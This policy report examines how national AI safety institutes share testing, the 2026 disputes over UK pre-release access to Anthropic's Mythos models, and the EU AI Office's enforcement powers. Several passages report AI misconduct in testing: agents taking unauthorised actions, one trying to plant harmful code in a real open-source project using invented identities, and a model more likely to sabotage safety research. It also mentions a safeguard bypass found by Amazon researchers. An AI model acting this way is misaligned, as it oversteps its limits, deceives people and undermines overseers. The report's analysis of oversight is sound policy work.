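The two later exercises combined the lead-agency and federated designs. Singapore acted as lead agency, running the models in every language, writing the instructions for human graders and leading the analysis. The grading was federated, with each member judging the answers in its own languages. This spared smaller institutes the work of setting up the tests, but most of them did not practise running one.

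Several members went further. Australia and Japan repeated the language tests in Mandarin and Japanese on their own systems. In the agent exercise, France tried a different model and a revised prompt for the automated grader. South Korea ran one agent at eleven temperatures, five times each, and found no significant effect on safety. Australia drew on five outside organisations, including the national science agency's data unit and two private firms, according to its Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). A small institute can use outside experts in this way if its country has them.

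Kenya translated prompts, wrote tasks, judged answers and helped analyse the cybersecurity results, but is not listed among the members that ran models. It gained practice in designing and judging tests, though whether it could now run one by itself is unknown.

The United States took part in neither of the later exercises, which is consistent with the claim that it has withdrawn from joint testing. The cybersecurity teams did use CAISI's published version of the harder benchmark, though.

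South Korea and Singapore have since continued testing as a pair, which lets them study a question in depth without waiting for eight other institutes. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), published in January, describes their joint test of whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work. Singapore AISI (2026) published a longer report in June. The two institutes agreed on the agent's main features and gave it 12 tasks, such as helping a new employee start work. They looked for five kinds of leak, including disclosing passwords and sending internal information to outsiders. Singapore AISI warns that an agent can complete its task correctly and still mishandle data.

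None of the three exercises tested whether the members can keep a secret. They used public or newly written tasks of modest danger, simulated tools, and models that were already available, so a leak would have done little harm. The exercises are therefore no evidence that ten institutes could safely share a range like Zero Energy or an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

### What evaluators should fix and report

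The guidance that the members completed in July 2026 turns many of these lessons into instructions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends that evaluators write down what they want to measure and then split the questions. They should use a handful for early experiments, 70 to 80% for refining prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final score. Otherwise an evaluator could tune a prompt to the questions used for scoring and report a score that the model would not reach on new ones.

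Evaluators should record:

- the model version, and the company or server that ran it;
- the temperature and other settings that control randomness, and how much reasoning the model could do;
- whether safeguards were on;
- the number of attempts, and how the evaluator combined their results;
- the prompts, the scoring rules and the version of the test code.

They should also keep full logs, including those of any automated grader, and compare a sample of the grader's verdicts with human ones. They should report uncertainty and read transcripts for errors, as the members had agreed in February, and also look for cheating and for signs that the model detected it was being tested.

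The members recommend that evaluators always use the same scoring when they compare models. Prompts may differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. The American and British teams could therefore have followed this guidance in 2024 and still published 82.7 and 73.3 for the same reading test, but readers would have known why the scores differed.

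The guidance covers only ready-made tests with automatic grading. It leaves out agents, safeguards, building new tests and interpreting results, although the members note that many of the practices also suit agents. It therefore largely excludes the tests of most concern to governments, such as attacks on a simulated company network. Evaluators should keep their logs but need not show them to other institutes. The members also left open which steps an evaluator with little money should take first, which matters most to the smallest institutes.

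Much of the guidance builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. CAISI wrote the draft, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened it for public comment from 30 January to 31 March 2026. The draft has three parts, on choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guidance follows the first two parts closely, often refers readers to the draft for detail, and adds more about elicitation for outside evaluators. Both documents are voluntary.

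### What mutual recognition would need

Comparable methods would let one institute understand another's results, but mutual recognition would require it to rely on them. National measurement laboratories, which keep a country's standards for quantities such as mass and temperature, have relied on each other's results in this way since 1999, when the laboratories of 38 countries signed a mutual recognition arrangement. Its purpose was to have a calibration certificate from one laboratory accepted by the others.

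The arrangement depends on regular comparisons in which several laboratories measure the same object, such as a metal weight sent from one to the next. Each reports a value and its uncertainty before seeing the others' results. The organisers calculate a reference value from the results and publish how far each laboratory's value is from it. Experts from other laboratories also review each laboratory's procedures. A public database then lists what each laboratory can measure and how precisely. Recognition covers only the listed measurements, so a laboratory listed only for weighing is not recognised for measuring temperature.

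AI institutes could copy much of this. Kenya might earn recognition for tests in Kiswahili and the UK for cyber ranges. Open-weight models could serve as the travelling weight, because every institute can download an identical copy. Closed models are less suitable, because a developer can alter a model without changing its name, and the company that runs it can affect its performance.

The institutes would also have to leave their first results uncorrected, because a comparison meant to support recognition should measure how often an institute gets the answer right by itself. In the pilot, Singapore corrected its score after comparing it with two others. That was the right way to find a fault in the code, but an institute whose results others accept without repeating the tests will have no partner's score to compare with its own.

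Agreeing on a reference value would be harder for these institutes than for laboratories weighing the same object, where a value in the middle is usually the best estimate. If ten institutes look for the most dangerous thing a model can do, nine may miss it and one may find the right prompt. The highest score could then be the best estimate, provided the model did not cheat, and an institute close to the average could be badly wrong. Members would have to agree on how to choose the reference value for each kind of test and how far from it an institute's result may be. The uncertainty each institute states would have to cover differences in prompts and settings as well as the number of questions.

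Somebody would also have to organise the comparisons, review the institutes and keep the public list, and the Network has announced no permanent staff for this. Some preparatory work has begun elsewhere. In June 2026 the standards bodies of South Korea, Singapore, the UK, Australia and Canada signed a memorandum on AI, which The Korea Times (2026) describes as groundwork for later international rules. The memorandum covers testing methods and guidelines for conformity assessment, the process of checking that a product meets a standard. The institutes that test advanced models did not sign it, and it does not oblige anyone to accept another country's results.

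## Who could test American models before release in 2026

The Network's members ran their joint exercises on models that were already available. To test an unreleased model, an institute needs the developer's consent, and in 2026 the US government intervened in who could receive American developers' models. As far as is known, the UK's AI Security Institute had better access than any other institute outside the United States, but Anthropic released one of its most capable models without giving it to the institute first.

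### The British-American partnership

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test advanced models together, exchange staff, and share research and model access. The AI Security Institute lists two joint pre-release evaluations from that year, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and one of OpenAI's o1 in December. Neither institute had to rely on the other's report, so this was a federated design with two members.

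The British and American institutes still test models together. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its cyber skills trailed those of the leading closed American models. Neither government can ask the developer of a Chinese model to delay the other's access, because the developer is based in neither country.

### Mythos Preview and the European agencies

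Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it believed the model could make large cyberattacks more likely. It let 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, use the model to secure their own systems through Project Glasswing. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), more than 40 unnamed organisations and US government agencies also had access.

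The British AI Security Institute also tested a pre-release version of the model for signs that it would sabotage AI safety research, and published its findings on the model's cyber skills about a week after Anthropic's announcement. In August, Granados Hernández wrote for the think tank CEPA that the institute was the only non-American body Anthropic had allowed to judge the model's safety.

Other European governments had much less access. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The BSI gained some insight into how the model worked but could not test it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* attributes the British lead to expertise. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff, some of them recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and could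 pay above normal government rates. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff but had struggled to fill important posts.

On 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a committee of the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. Within days OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its own new cyber model, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. By 3 June, according to Chatham House, the EU said Anthropic had made an offer too. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not begin testing an Anthropic model of this class until 10 September, about five months after the UK institute published its first results.

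### The export controls of June

In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to let US agencies test new models for 30 days before release. The arrangement is voluntary. Chatham House reports that some technology companies lobbied against an earlier draft with a longer testing period. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to pre-release reviews in the United States, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

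The government used much stronger means on 12 June. By then Anthropic had released one model in two versions, Fable 5, which has strict safeguards and is for the public, and Mythos 5, which has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to provide either version to any "foreign person", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both versions off for everyone, including Americans.

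The order reportedly came after Amazon researchers found a way past the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the treasury secretary, and the letter arrived within about a day. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the government's security concern.

The British institute had already tested Mythos 5, and Anthropic included the findings in its system card, a published report on the model's abilities and risks. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Under the June rule, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the institute continue testing.

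Americans regained access first. *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026) reported on 27 June that more than 100 companies and institutions could use Mythos 5 again. Rasser dates the public return of Fable 5 to 30 June, while other accounts give 1 July. British testers were using Mythos 5 again in July, when the model attempted an attack on real people during one of their cyber tests.

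Whether the government had the legal power to do this is still in dispute. The government relied on export-control law, but Rasser cites a Harvard Law Review analysis noting that the software never leaves the country when a foreigner sends questions to a model on American servers. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June. Foreign institutes can test closed models remotely, so if export law does not cover remote use, Washington would need another legal power or the developers' cooperation to keep them out.

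### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given Mythos 5.1 to the British institute before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. The British government responded that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

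The institute could still use Fable 5.1 as any customer could, but that was a poor substitute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that two private firms sent Fable 5.1 more than 13,000 requests in total without getting a working attack from the model alone. With its safeguards off, the same model wrote working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser. Testing the public version would therefore have revealed a lot about the safeguards but very little about the model's underlying ability to write attacks.

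On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" and called this "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

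Anthropic did not comment on the request. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it had said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and it was working with the government to extend access to "a broader set of domestic and international partners as quickly as possible".

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute would keep its pre-release access, which the UK had worked closely with the United States to secure. He said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

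Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days without access matches the interval between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1. The institute did not have the model when it was released on 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's report, and it is unclear whether the institute received it afterwards.

### What is confirmed

Much of this account comes from officials who would not give their names.

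| Claim | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic did not give the UK institute Mythos 5.1 before release | Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the lack of access | Financial Times report |
| The White House asked developers to make the UK wait | No confirmation from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic | A senior US official, to Politico; a British official, to Bloomberg |
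| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | No explanation from Anthropic | Politico reported that the company appeared to have agreed to the request |
| The White House withdrew the request | Narayan said that the UK would keep its access | Telegraph report |

The request was very probably made, because two officials from different governments described it and Narayan's later remarks make little sense without it. There is less evidence for the American side of the withdrawal. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, cites only the Telegraph for it, and representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters when the story was published.

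The link between the request and Mythos 5.1 is the least certain part of this account. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points to another possible factor, an incident in the British institute's own tests that summer. The institute had given agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person who approves changes. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations.

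A pause of this kind could explain why the institute did not run cyber tests on Mythos 5.1. It explains less well why the institute also did not test the model's behaviour in safety research, which it had tested in Mythos Preview, or why American organisations went ahead with testing. The request and the pause may both have contributed.

### Access since October

The next two major releases suggest that the British institute regained access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its system card has a section on the institute's tests, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, so the institute must have had the model before the card was finished. OpenAI supplied GPT-6.2 Astra for the Zero Energy test of 10 to 13 November, before the model's release and with its cyber safeguards off.

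Neither case shows whether US agencies had finished their reviews first. The White House may have dropped its claim to go first, or it may have kept that claim and the agencies finished early enough to leave the British some time to test.

### What each country received

By autumn, governments fell into several groups, according to what Anthropic had given them.

| Recipient | What it received from Anthropic |
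|---|---|
| US agencies | Access to Mythos Preview by early June |
| UK institute | Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 before or around their announcement; not Mythos 5.1 before release; Mythos 5.2 by its release |
| European Union | Talks in spring; an offer of access by early June; Mythos 5 for ENISA from 10 September, but not Mythos 5.1 at that time |
| Germany's BSI | Talks about Mythos Preview, without a chance to test it, as of April |
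| Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system | Reported agreement in May to give it a briefing |
| Most other governments | No access as of early June |

Governments in the last group could read what the UK institute published. For instance, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) covers the institute's report in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved Cooling Tower, the institute's second simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts. A reader in Nairobi or Seoul could learn from this that the danger was growing. But the Kenyan government could not tell from any published score whether the model could break into Kenya's own payment systems, or whether its safeguards held in Kiswahili.

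Some governments may have received more in private. The British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that test findings inform the institute's work with national security partners and international counterparts, but does not list who receives what. The institute's partnership with Australia, signed in May, covers good testing practice and research findings. The partnership's public summary does not mention access to models, unlike the summary of the 2024 agreement with the United States.

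### The case for American agencies going first

The US official's argument is somewhat persuasive. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If American agencies receive such a model first, they can look for flaws in their own systems and repair them before anyone else can use the model to attack. Other countries would also benefit from repairs to software that everyone uses.

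They would not benefit when the flaw was in one of their own systems. The British health service and British electricity companies run software and networks that no American agency will check, so each week of delay leaves the UK less time to prepare. Narayan announced in October that two British pilot projects using advanced AI had found more than 1,000 possible weak points in government systems.

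The request also singled out a foreign government while private American testers kept testing. METR (2026), a research organisation in California that evaluates AI models, recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, the day before Politico's story. It had remote access to the model under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic. A British government tester with the same access would not need the model to leave the developer's servers either. Testing can still go wrong, as the UK institute's summer incident shows, but the official did not give this as a reason.

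The timing suggests that both governments could have tested before release. METR tested Mythos 5.2 47 days before Anthropic released it. If US agencies had received the model at the same time and taken the full 30 days mentioned in the executive order, the British institute would have had 17 days left. It needed four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, although the range had taken months to build. However, METR tested an early version, and some findings might not have held for the final one. If a developer finished a model only days before launch, a second government would also have no time to test it, unless the two tested side by side as they did in 2024.

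### The United States as lead agency

The September request would have had American agencies test first, but a lead agency also has to report its results to the others. No official is reported to have offered the UK the results of the American reviews, and the rules for those reviews were not public. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, found fears in the UK that only the US government would review the most advanced models.

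An American result would also have had no independent check before release. In the 2024 pilot, such a check exposed the fault in Singapore's score. The institute in the lead might not have been the best tester. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argued that the British institute has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart, and called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent".

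Going first reduces the number of organisations that hold a dangerous model, at least for a while, but the reduction was small in this case. More than 100 American companies and institutions had Mythos 5 before the controls ended, so one allied government institute would have added little to that number. The institute might add more risk than an ordinary user, because it tests with safeguards off and its logs can contain working attacks.

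In April the UK acted somewhat like a lead agency for countries without access and published its main findings. The arrangement was informal, since the institute chose what to publish and no government had agreed to rely on it. Rasser proposes a firmer arrangement for the United States, with a security review agency set up by law and a path towards mutual recognition among allies. Allies would need to see the agency's methods and findings before they could rely on its reviews.

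### Whether a central body would have fared better

Like the UK, a central body without legal powers would have depended on the developer's consent and the wishes of the US government. The June rule would probably have restricted it more than the UK. The rule covered every "foreign person", so the body's non-American staff would have needed a licence to use Mythos 5 even if the body were based in Washington. American officials might also trust a body answerable to ten governments less than they trust the British, with whom they have shared intelligence for decades.

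A central body might bargain better with companies. Chatham House argues that countries negotiating as a bloc can appeal to interests they share with AI developers, such as keeping customers' trust and avoiding widespread disruption. The European Union is a large bloc, but it waited months longer than the UK for a model it could test. It also had fewer specialists in testing these models, so the comparison suggests that size cannot replace expertise, but doesn't show that size is useless.

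In September the main obstacle may have been the US government. Ten countries complaining together might have changed its mind sooner than the UK did alone, but the United States would presumably be one of the ten and could oppose the complaint from within the group. Having separate institutes also means that one can get access when another is refused. In the first half of September, OpenAI had just supplied the British with GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 from them, and ENISA was starting work on Mythos 5. If all testing had gone through one body, a single refusal would have shut out every member.

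If the United States had promised in advance to let a central body test American models, that body would have had more secure access. The same promise to the British institute would have protected the institute's access just as well.

### What British expertise secured

Developers had good reason to keep inviting the UK institute to test their models, because it had the expertise to find serious faults before the public did. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that all were fixed before release. By August 2026, the institute had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind.

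Those agreements did not bind the US government. In the CEPA article, Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, called its partnership with the American government "very robust" a month before the White House request became public. He may still have been right about the two institutes, which had published their assessment of Kimi K3 that summer. The request came from the White House, which had never signed the 2024 partnership.

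The institute probably regained access through political contacts as well as expertise. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, and Narayan mentioned a recent AI summit associated with King Charles that had brought ministers and technology executives together. A smaller country with equally good testers might not have had such contacts. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and called any UK strategy that relied on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". The November tests show that the institute is still useful to developers, but they do not rebut his argument about Washington.

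Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, drew a different lesson and argued that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but it would have had little effect on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI law, said similarly in April that the EU had been sidelined over Mythos Preview because Anthropic had not put the model on the market. However, Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, was on general release. A law that covered the underlying model, whatever name and safeguards it was sold with, could therefore have given the British a right to ask for it, though the US government could still have forbidden Anthropic to comply.

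## The European AI Office as one evaluator for 27 countries

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, test AI models on behalf of all 27 member states and fine developers that refuse access. The Commission acts through its AI Office. For advanced models, this is a hub-and-spoke design backed by law. The Commission has held its enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, and it is not known to have forced any developer to hand over a model.

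### Who supervises what

The Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. A system is a finished product, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls this a hybrid of centralised and decentralised enforcement.

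In 2026 a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved supervision of some systems to the Office as well. Under *Article 75*, as the European Commission publishes it, the Office alone now supervises systems whose maker also built the underlying model, except for uses such as critical infrastructure, policing and banking. It also supervises systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

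If a Polish company builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, the Office supervises the model and a Polish authority supervises the tool. If the tool counts as high-risk and the authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the Office for help. The Office then has 30 days to supply any information it considers relevant.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their national authorities under the AI Act, but Marcelin found only eight of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

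### From a first question to a fine

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says the Office prefers to start with technical discussions with developers and keeps formal powers for cases where those discussions are not enough.

The first formal step is to request documents and information under Article 91. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) considers this power the foundation of the others because the Office cannot judge a developer's compliance without reliable information.

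*Article 92*, in the European Commission's online text, allows the Office to evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. In either case, it must first consult the board of member states but does not need the board's approval.

To carry out the evaluation, the Commission can request access to the model, but it has to state its reasons and set a deadline. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what it may ask for, including source code, the model's trained parameters and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose limits that seriously hinder the test. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs of what the testers do, so that the developer doesn't learn the test questions.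 These rules took effect on 10 August, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a guide by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

The British institute had to ask OpenAI to turn off the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas the Commission could demand this for a model within its jurisdiction.

Under Article 93, if the Office finds a serious problem, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the law.

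The European Commission's text of *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but the current text of Article 101 sets the same 3% maximum for refusals as for other breaches. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

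### The panel, the board and national institutes

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can send the Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, and such an alert is one of the grounds for an evaluation. The Commission can also appoint panel members to do the testing.

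The board has one representative from each member state. It coordinates and advises but does not direct the Office's tests. A government that wanted a model tested could press for a test on the board but could not order one.

National evaluation institutes have no powers over general-purpose models under the Act. France's INESIA cannot use Article 92 to demand access to a model, and the Office does not have to show INESIA its test logs. The national authorities that supervise AI systems have the right to ask the Office for information, so INESIA would have that right only if France made it one of them.

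INESIA could still pass its findings to the board through France's representative, and the Commission might appoint it as an outside evaluator if it met the conditions on independence and security.

### What the Office tests and what it buys

The Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the safety and compliance units together and reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, which would bring the two units to roughly 110. Christoph reports that the research group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

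The cyber tests in the agent exercise are the clearest public example of testing by the Office itself. It pays contractors to do much of its other testing. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender worth €9.08 million in six lots. Five of them cover particular risks: cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, wider effects on society, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* puts the cyber lot at €2 million and the CBRN lot at €1.8 million.

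The research organisation FAR.AI and its partners will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of advanced models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. One partner, SecureBio, had already won a contract to develop biological tests for CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). Its experience with both governments could make American and European tests more alike, but a mistake in its methods could then affect both.

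Developers pay for some further tests. Most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, which asks them to use qualified outside evaluators and send the reports to the Office. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that most leading evaluators of unreleased models are based outside the EU. It promises support for an EU evaluation capacity in 2027, which would give developers a European option and draw on member states' expertise. INESIA would be an obvious candidate to take part.

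An evaluator that depends on a developer's money has a reason to please that developer. The Office therefore plans to score evaluators on their skills and independence, and 19 organisations discussed its proposal in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission's *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on evaluators who work inside a developer for long periods with access similar to an employee's.

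The think tank CEPS argues in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) that the Office needs its own ability to test models' attack skills, so that it does not depend on developers' accounts. The legal right to a model's source code is of little use without people who can analyze it. Contractors can provide some of this expertise, but the Office still needs enough skilled staff to notice when a contractor's test is poor.

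### One legal counterpart for developers

A developer that sells a model across the EU answers to one supervisor for that model, so it faces one set of requests and one possible fine. An evaluation by the Office produces one official finding for all 27 countries. Christoph contrasts this with EU data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce, and critics have complained of poor resources and inconsistent decisions there.

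This consistency has limits, because national authorities can still reach different conclusions about similar products that other companies build on the same model. And because no national institute has a right to repeat the Office's tests with the same access, a mistake by the Office could go unnoticed in every country. Wrongly judging a model safe would be harder to catch than wrongly judging one dangerous, because the developer would have no reason to object and nobody else would have seen the evidence.

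### Expertise in the member states

The arrangement does less to build local capacity. A member state benefits from the Office's work without employing any model testers, so its finance ministry may see little reason to pay for them. The Office also recruits from the same small group of specialists as national institutes. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the safety unit had hired people from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. In 2026, the Office appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser, a post it had struggled to fill.

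There is no good evidence yet that national expertise is shrinking. Duplication may be a more immediate problem, because INESIA, the Office's contractors and the planned EU evaluation capacity could all build similar cyber tests. ENISA is also preparing a testing platform with the Commission's research centre, though the action plan reserves it for trying out AI in cyber defence and excludes tests of compliance with the Act.

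Some overlap would still be worth funding, since the Network's joint exercises exposed failures specific to one language as well as mistakes by testers. The EU has 24 official languages, and a safety unit of about 40 people cannot cover them all. The Commission could pay national institutes to test models in their own languages and give them the access they need to do so. This would build local skills without creating 27 legal counterparts.

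### Rules on confidentiality

Authorities must secure the information they obtain under the Act and delete data as soon as they no longer need it, according to *Article 78 Confidentiality*, Springlex's online copy of the article. Deletion leaves less to steal but makes old results harder to check, so the Office has to decide how long it needs its logs.

Even with central testing, sensitive material can be held in more than one place. The CBRN consortium alone has at least six members. The tender notice, *artificial intelligence act* (AuftragSelect's copy), requires contractors to develop evaluation tools that are private to the Commission, but the people who write secret questions about pathogens still know those questions. The Commission must check outside experts' security arrangements before appointing them to carry out evaluations, and can dismiss anyone who fails to maintain those arrangements.

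The Commission's power to fine developers can also expose test material, a risk that institutes with only an advisory role don't face. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer the documents cited in its preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed. A limited number of outside lawyers and technical experts working for the developer can see more of the file. The Commission may withhold its internal documents, but it might have to reveal some test material to prove its case.

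Sharing confidential information with countries outside the EU is harder. Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to exchange it with foreign "regulatory authorities" that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. The British institute and CAISI are not regulators, so it is doubtful that this permission covers them. The Office can freely share methods with the rest of the Network, but it may be unable to share the logs needed to explain why two scores differ.

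Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises Article 78 for favouring secrecy too heavily and proposes giving regulators enforceable access on confidential terms. This would help national authorities that need information about a model, but more copies of that information would be held in more places.

### The powers in use

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received them, but did not name the companies.

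The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had used its power to demand access to a model. ENISA's work with Mythos 5, which began in September, followed an offer that Anthropic had made before the powers took effect. The Act expects the Office to ask for information before it evaluates a developer's compliance, so four months without a demand is not evidence of timidity. Without one, though, nobody knows how quickly a developer would obey or how well the Office would use what it received.

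### Models that are not on the EU market

In May, during the dispute over Mythos Preview, a Commission spokesman said the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed" once its powers began in August, LaCasse reported. The law may not allow this for every model, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

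The law firm CMS thought, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, that Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing in the case of Mythos Preview. The Act also covers systems whose output people use in the EU, but CMS found it unclear whether this would cover a model that is blocked in Europe and then used to attack European computers.

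The Office gets some warning of new models. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and those that signed the code must finish their risk assessment two weeks before they put the model on the EU market. Neither duty clearly gives the Office a right to test a model that the developer keeps out of Europe.

The Commission has a stronger case when a developer sells a restricted version of a model in the EU. If Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to Europeans, the Commission can argue that its right to employee-level access includes the same model with its safeguards off. With that access, it would learn most of what it could from testing Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version.

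Open-weight models are easy to test, but CEPS points out that copies spread across websites in many countries, so an order to withdraw a dangerous model would come too late.

The US government could still forbid the developer of a closed American model to comply, just as it cut off foreign users in June. The developer would then have to break American law, risk a European fine or take its model off the EU market. In its action plan, the Commission promises guidance by the end of 2026 that will include contingency measures in case a foreign government cuts off access to models with advanced cyber skills.

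## WHO regional offices

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, has six regional offices, each of which answers both to headquarters in Geneva and to the governments in its region. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, serves one region and answers to no worldwide body. Governments that wanted regional AI institutes under a central body would have to decide, as the WHO's founders did, how to divide authority between the regional institutes and the central body.

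### How the six regions came about

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), one of the regional bodies, is older than the WHO. It began in Washington in 1902 under a different name. The *1946 Constitution of the World Health Organization* provided that existing regional health organisations should join the WHO "in due course" and by mutual consent. PAHO joined without dissolving. Under a 1949 agreement, summarised in the WHO's staff manual (WHO, 2011), PAHO's governing meeting also serves as the WHO's regional committee for the Americas, and PAHO's bureau as the regional office.

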